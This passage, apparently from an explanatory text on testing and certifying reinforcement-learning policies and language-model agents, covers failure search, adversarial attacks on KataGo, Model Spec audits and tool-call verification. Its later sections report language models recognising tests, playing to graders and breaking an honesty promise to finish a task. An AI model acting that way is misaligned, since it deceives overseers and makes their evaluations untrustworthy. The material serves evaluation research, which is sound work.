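Repeated testing could undermine this confidence, as it does when a developer keeps retraining until a version passes. For a single check, 459 runs without a failure would be enough, but Curcio and colleagues require well over 1,000. A policy that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so even with a hundred checks, the chance of certifying such a policy would be less than 0.5%.

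The researchers applied the same safety check to 25 policies from a public collection, trained with standard algorithms to control simulated walking robots. Nineteen failed. A single failure is enough to fail the check, so a policy that fails in 0.1% of runs would fail a 1,000-run check 63% of the time. The result therefore does not prove that those 19 policies fail in more than 1% of scenarios. Still, developers who publish only an average return would have no reason to notice such failures.

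On the humanoid robot, the hardest of these tasks, SMC-ES certified a minimum return of 12,240, higher than the best average return among the standard methods compared, which was 11,888. On the four-legged Ant, the certified minimum was 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133. The certificates take a lot of computation to produce. Training the humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 core-hours, while the standard methods took 5 to 20 hours with one graphics processor.

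The method in Curcio et al. supports the claim that their humanoid falls in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the simulator's usual start states. These states all lie close to one standing pose, so the certificate does not cover a robot that is off balance at the start. Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but their method does not support this.

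They also certified policies with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors, which lowered the humanoid's minimum return to 10,978. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) later used a similar loop for policies intended for physical robots. Adding noise makes a certificate more relevant to a real machine, but the limit still applies only to simulated scenarios.

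### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Finding even one failure can take a long time. In random simulations of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu in level flight, about one run in 88,000 was unsafe.

#### Importance sampling

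*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. In the earlier example of a cart at 5 m and 2 m/s whose brakes fail on 10% of attempts, the crash rate is 1.99%. A tester can raise the brakes' failure rate to 50% in the simulation, so that 44% of runs end in a crash. Each crash then counts as only a fraction of one:

weight = probability of the run in reality / probability of the run in the simulation

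If the first two attempts to brake both fail, a crash is certain. This happens in 1% of real runs and 25% of simulated ones, so each such simulated run counts as 0.04 of a crash. The weighted average is still 1.99%, but the tester needs only about 1/29 as many runs for an equally precise estimate. If the real brakes failed on 1% of attempts, the crash rate would be 0.02%, and the tester would need only about 1/2,500 as many runs.

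The method can also give a badly misleading estimate. If the tester makes brake failures more common but never starts the cart at 3 m/s, the estimate will leave out the crashes at that speed and still look precise.

#### Adaptive stress testing

In *adaptive stress testing*, a second agent learns to make the policy fail by controlling the disturbances, such as whether the brakes work on each attempt. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for using unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes one. For the cart at 5 m and 2 m/s, that sequence is two brake failures in a row, which accounts for about half of the crash risk.

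The search gives engineers a plausible failure to fix first, but it does not give them a failure rate, because it is designed to favour runs that end in failure.

#### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* starts with ordinary test cases and changes them slightly, keeping the changes that produce new behaviour or bring the system closer to failure. Suppose a fuzzer starts the cart 10 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and it stops with 1 m to spare. Starting from 10.2 m leaves 1.2 m to spare, so the fuzzer tries shorter distances instead. Moving the start 0.2 m closer each time, it finds a crash from 8.8 m on its eighth run. With starts drawn at random from service, where the crash rate is 1%, finding a crash would take 100 runs on average. But the fuzzer's advantage depends on someone having chosen a starting speed of 3 m/s.

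#### Search guided by a model

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin et al., 2025) uses a rough model of the policy to decide where to search for failures. It groups states from logged runs into clusters and records how often the policy moves from one cluster to another. A model checker then looks for a route to an unsafe cluster. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the policy is safe, because the logged runs may not include the dangerous transitions.

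The search therefore continues in the real environment, starting from the states with the highest estimated risk. If a group of small networks gives similar outputs for a state, that state probably resembles the logged data, so the search alters it to reduce the resemblance. A separate network, the *risk critic*, estimates the future safety cost, and the search records a violation when this estimate exceeds a threshold.

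Le and colleagues allowed each search 100 runs. The model checker alone found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The guided search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a navigation task, more than either the fuzzer DRLFuzz or a search that looked only for unfamiliar states. On a simulated insulin-dosing task, DRLFuzz found the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to the logged data. DRLFuzz was also the fastest, taking 2.5 seconds on the navigation task.

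These numbers do not show how much the guidance helps, because the experiments did not include random testing for comparison. Random testing might also have found many violations in policies that fail this readily. In addition, a recorded violation is a high estimate from the risk critic, not an observed crash. A tester should replay each one and check that the policy could reach the altered state from a permitted start.

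Le and colleagues also state a guarantee that the chance of missing any violation is at most δ. It assumes that the model includes every unsafe run or at least marks its starting point as risky, that the risk critic is accurate in every state, and that the familiarity test rarely fails. The first assumption looks doubtful in their experiments, where the model preserved the policy's action in just over 83% of clusters on the navigation task, but only 51% in the maze and 37% for insulin dosing.

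Weak comparisons are common in this field. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *Testing reinforcement learning systems* and found that many problems remain, including a reliance on simple tasks and poorly developed *test oracles*, the procedures that decide whether a run has failed. Until more studies compare their methods with random testing that uses the same amount of computation, testers should run that comparison on the policy they are testing.

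### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

So far, the situations a policy meets have come from some distribution, possibly one unknown to the tester. But an opponent can choose them instead. The clearest evidence of how this can affect a policy comes from the board game Go, where programs have been stronger than the best humans for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it won more than 97% of games.

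The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo fails to detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without retraining the attacker, and human experts learned to carry it out.

A thousand straight wins against ordinary opponents would have put KataGo's loss rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only against opponents of that kind. Self-play had the same limitation, because two copies of a program with the same flaw are unlikely to steer the game towards positions that expose it.

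#### Three attempted defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each one. KataGo's developer had already used the first in training, starting a small share of the self-play games from positions based on the ring attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

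KataGo plays better when it examines more continuations before each move. The table measures this search in *visits*. For the December 2023 network, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
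| | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

With the defences, attackers generally won less often than the original had, and more search usually lowered their win rate further. But new attackers still beat all three defended programs, mostly with variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and equally easy to stop, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably protect it against others. The "gift" attack worked differently, inducing KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

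Training the gift attacker also took only 6% of the computation used to train its target, and the separately trained ring attacker took less than 5%. But defending against a fixed attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, attack training used 18 times as much computation as defence training. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and suggest looking for faster ways to generate them.

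#### The position in 2026

KataGo remains far stronger than people in normal play. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played it with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026) reports that he still lost the first game badly before winning the match 2–1.

The weakness to strange play seems to persist. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said in an August livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing deliberately bizarre moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the report gives no game records or win rates. But his claim fits the experiments' main result, that a program's strength in normal play predicts little about how it plays in positions an opponent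 can choose.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

A search may find no failure because it looked in the wrong places. Suppose the fuzzer can start the cart only from 10 to 13 m, the range that occurs in service at 3 m/s. It begins at 10.2 m and finds that the margin shrinks as the distance falls, so it moves down to 10 m, where the cart stops 1 m from the wall. Every permitted step from there increases the margin, so the search ends without a crash. Yet the cart crashes from 10.5 m. The margin grows up to that point, then drops below zero because the cart coasts for one second longer.

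The same thing happened in the Go experiments. Three of the nine attackers did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, but the ninth attacker later beat all of those versions, so the earlier results had not shown that they were robust. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had become stuck on poor strategies.

A tester cannot use the binomial formula to calculate a policy's failure rate in service from a directed search, because the search does not draw its runs at random from the conditions the policy meets there. A thousand directed runs without a violation therefore do not limit the failure rate to 0.3%, and 94 violations in 100 directed runs do not mean that the policy fails 94% of the time.

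A tester can measure how good a search is by planting faults and counting how many it finds. For example, the tester could alter the cart's policy so that it coasts between 4.8 and 5 m at 2 m/s, which always causes a crash. If the search misses this fault, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. If it finds the fault, that is some evidence that it would find similar ones. However, a search that varies only the starting distance at 2 m/s could pass this test without ever trying 3 m/s.

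## Language-model agents and other very large policies

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible token a probability, and the program around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A run is a whole conversation or task. The reward often comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores the result. A language-model agent can write *tool calls*, which are structured requests to other programs, for example to search a database or refund a customer.

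Language-model agents and other very large policies almost never meet a state they saw in training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, and real conversations can run to thousands of tokens. Developers can test a language model much as they test any other policy, but they cannot yet prove much about its behaviour.

### What stands in the way of a proof

A verifier needs a region of inputs, such as the cart's box of distances and speeds. Text is hard to describe as a region because its length varies, while a verification query has a fixed number of inputs, and because no word lies halfway between two others. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier can bound the output over small changes to those numbers. But most of the altered lists match no token, and rephrasing a question can change the numbers a great deal, so a proof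 about small changes doesn't cover paraphrases.

The network itself is also harder to analyse. Most language models are *transformers*, which rely on *attention*, a calculation that lets each position in the text draw on others:

weight of token i = e^(aᵢ) / Σ e^(aⱼ)

output = Σ (weight of token i) × vᵢ

Here aᵢ is a relevance score and vᵢ is what token i contributes. Each score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the text. A solver can check a ReLU network one linear case at a time, but it cannot do this for attention, because attention's products and exponentials remain nonlinear however finely the solver divides the inputs.

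Bounds are still possible, but they easily become loose. Suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, and both have the value 1. The attention weights always add up to 1, so the output is exactly 1. Interval bounds put each weight between 0.12 and 0.88 and treat the weights as independent, which gives an output between 0.24 and 1.76. A transformer has many such layers, and each one starts from the loose range that the previous one produced.

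In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list one transformer method among the formal verifiers. The method covers only single decisions, does not handle safety rules, and is not ready for use on reinforcement learning policies. The size of language models is another obstacle. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 117 billion parameters, about 850 times as many as the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the 2026 verification competition.

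A closed-loop check would also need a model of the environment. Part of that model is trivial, because each new token is added to the text. The rest would have to describe what users, websites and other programs send back, and nobody can write equations for that.

Finally, the rule is hard to write. "Brake" means a score above 0, but no formula over tokens picks out the harmful answers. The same list of drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else.

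### Written principles as requirements

Developers publish principles instead of a formula. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic uses an equivalent document, its constitution, in training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating good judgment. Clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, which helps auditors. The constitution nevertheless relies mostly on explaining the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains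 that more capable models need judgment where instructions run out. Relying on judgment may well produce better behaviour, but it gives auditors fewer explicit rules to check answers against. Because these documents are revised, a compliance score also applies only to a particular version of the document and of the model.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about developers' processes, and finds significant gaps in both. Audits like those described next provide evidence about how models behave.

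### From a clause to a grade

OpenAI's own audit shows the procedure most clearly. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, divided the text-only parts of the Model Spec into 225 focus areas, each built on one important clause, and wrote 596 prompts to test them. The steps for each prompt are:

1. Take a clause, such as the one telling the model to follow all instructions except those that conflict with an instruction from a higher authority.
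2. Write a short conversation in which the clause matters. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three.
3. Write a *rubric*, a sentence or two on what compliance means here. In this case only a single haiku complies.
4. Check the rubric against invented answers that people have labelled as compliant or not.
5. Collect the model's answer and have a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, score it from 1 to 7 with the Model Spec and the rubric in view.
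6. Repeat the grading five times and take the median. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also simple everyday cases, with no attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, so it could misread a clause both when answering and when grading without lowering its score.

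The audit tests many clauses, with fewer than three prompts for each on average. Even if those prompts were a random sample of real use, three compliant answers would show only that the failure rate on that clause is below 63%, with 95% confidence. The audit is useful for comparing models and finding weak areas, but much less useful for certifying that a model obeys a particular clause.

#### Automating the search for prompts

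*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the work. One model proposes situations in which a clause might matter, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turns them into prompts. A judge scores the answers from 1 to 5, and the scores guide the next round. The final set has 20 prompts per clause, spread evenly over the judge's scores to include both good and bad answers.

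They then measured what they call *three-way consistency*: whether a company's model follows the company's own document according to the company's own model as judge. This is a low bar, and every company fell short of it:

| Company | Document | Clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 constitution | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, 2025 | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | Sparrow rules, 2022 | 23 | 64% |

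The ranking means little because each company was judged against a different document, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for an earlier system called Sparrow. The researchers also picked prompts to produce a mixture of results, so the scores are not failure rates in deployment. The models and documents are now several versions out of date.

A prompt that any polite model would handle well can't be used to test whether training on a particular document worked. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes giving an investigator model 40 areas where the behaviour the constitution calls for differs from that of a generally well-behaved model. The investigator builds scenarios that force a choice between the two, and each transcript is scored from −3 (a clear violation) to +3. This resembles the earlier precaution of adding a rule that a cart would fail if it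 always braked.

### When graders disagree

A grader can follow a clause too literally. One clause in the version of the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used instructs the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although the person in danger needed CPR. Most models scored badly on this clause because its two instructions conflict in a real emergency, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the models ignore emergencies.

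Graders also disagree when a specification is ambiguous. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.42. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness. For instance, o3 saw a violation in an answer about loan underwriting because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, despite the educational framing. In another case, the models disagreed about whether leaving out some relevant information breaks a principle about being factual.

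For rare outcomes, the choice of grader can matter more than anything else in the audit. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 responses to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The share they counted as "not a refusal" ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, a factor of 1.6, but the share they counted as actual compliance with the harmful request differed by a factor of more than 20. The same pattern appeared in a second set of responses, from a model that refused far more often. In the first set, the compliance shares still differed by a factor of at least 14.9 when any one grader was left out, so the disagreement was not due to a single outlier.

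When harmful answers are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 1,100 answers, so the reported rate will be about eleven times the true one. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. A statistical bound on a language model's failures is therefore a bound on what one grader flags, and a certificate should name the grader, its instructions and its error rate on answers that people have labelled.

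### Estimating very rare behaviour

A popular model may answer billions of queries a day, so a harmful answer that appears once in a million queries would appear thousands of times daily. As with robots, testers can look for such events with importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that resembles the original. The method draws answers from the unsafe version and weights each one by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the unsafe version. These weights are easier to get than for a physical machine, because a language model gives the probability of every token it writes. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of harmful output of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95%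 chance of containing no harmful answer.

Long answers make the weights less stable. If the original gives each token a probability 1% lower than the unsafe version does, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 0.00004. A few answers with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never produces, just as the cart estimate missed crashes at 3 m/s.

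This approach handles one query at a time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked what will happen over many more queries than a developer can test. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. This probability is tiny for most queries, but a larger set of queries is likely to include one with a higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in the set grows predictably with the number of queries.

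As a simplified example of the extrapolation, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. The highest probability rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries. If this trend continues, the worst of 10 million queries will produce the behaviour one time in ten, even though the behaviour was not seen in the test.

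Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions, over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Errors in the trend compound when it is extended that far. In the example, if the maximum grew eightfold per step instead of tenfold, the forecast three steps ahead would be almost double the true value. A larger danger is that the test queries differ from those the model receives in deployment, because then the tester is extrapolating the wrong trend.

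### When the model recognises a test

A language model reads the whole situation as text and may detect that it looks artificial, whereas the cart cannot detect that it is on a test track. If the model behaves differently as a result, test runs are no longer a sample of its behaviour in service, however carefully the tester chose the prompts.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests it will fail about five times, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. With 10,000 tests the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both limits are well below the true rate of 5%, and the extra tests moved the limit further from it.

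*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of recognition from experiments in which graders and users preferred different things. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and submitted code in the users' preferred style. Both models would have passed a simple audit. These transcripts are hand-picked, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

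#### Measuring whether a model plays to the grader

Training itself may encourage this behaviour. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, much as running to the coin and running to the end of the level looked identical in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency *reward-seeking*, and they devised a way to separate the two:

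1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. Train the other on documents that state the reverse.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The information about the grader never appears in the prompt, which makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran this task on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

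| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Later versions also followed the grader more often on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues separately compared gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on its tests. Switching the documents made the original follow the grader 33 percentage points more often and the copy 86 points more often.

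These results are strong for the versions tested, but the released o3 had further training. The invented documents also changed the models in other ways. In the early version, both sets of documents substantially lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

The 9% is as worrying for a certifier as the 87%. An auditor whose grader visibly rewarded honesty might have seen the late version keep its promises nine times out of ten, but could not have inferred from this what it would do under a different grader or none. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. On evaluations targeting this behaviour, two o3 versions reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

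Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise. In revising Petri, an automated auditing tool, Anthropic gave scenarios specific names and places, removed wording that hinted at a lack of oversight, and made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and moved them later in the conversation. These changes should help, but a model may still recognise a test without its output showing it. Auditors can avoid artificial prompts by grading a random sample of real conversations, but only once the model is in service.

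### Proofs about tool calls

An agent's tool calls are much easier to check than its prose. A refund request has a name, a recipient and an amount, so a rule about it can be as exact as a rule about distance and speed. On 1 December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of Greenlight, a service that enforces such rules the way a shield does.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a procedure in which the agent starts with no access to any tool or network address, and a team decides which connections to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and past tool calls. A solver then looks for conflicts between the rules and for routes to resources that the agent should not reach. Before approving a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.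 A gateway outside the agent, which the agent cannot alter, checks every tool call against the approved rules.

The solver considers every order in which the agent could make its calls, according to an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). Suppose an agent may read customer records and send email. Each permission is harmless alone, but reading a record and then emailing it to an outsider is a leak. The solver can find that sequence, and the team can add a rule that forbids outside email once the agent has read a record during the task. If the solver then finds no allowed sequence that breaks the requirement, the result is a proof that covers every sequence in its model, including those nobody thought to test.

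The proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its calls, so the size of the language model doesn't matter. For the same reason, it is not a proof about the language model. What AWS can claim breaks down as follows:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| No sequence of allowed calls breaks the formal requirement | proof, if the model of the tools is right |
| The agent's actual calls obey the rules | the gateway, for calls that pass through it |
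| The formal rules express what the company wants | human review |
| The agent acts well within the rules | nothing in the proof |

According to CBINEWS, AWS's documentation states several conditions on the first two claims. The analysis assumes that the tools' reports are true, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. The permissions check applies to the gateway the customer names and does not establish that the agent cannot reach a different one. The analysis also leaves some questions unanswered, just as network verifiers sometimes return "undecided".

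Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports the company's claim that a rule shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any situation. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a rule that holds in one scenario may fail in another. The guarantee comes from covering every scenario in the model at once.

Translating ordinary language into formal rules is the weakest step. AWS says its gateway analyses all the rules together and rejects a set with logical errors, such as conflicts. But a consistent set of rules can still fail to express what was intended. If a company wants no more than $500 refunded to a customer without approval, but the rule limits each refund to $500, two refunds of $300 will pass. Other requirements can't be stated exactly. As another analyst told CBINEWS, a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use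 good judgment with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.
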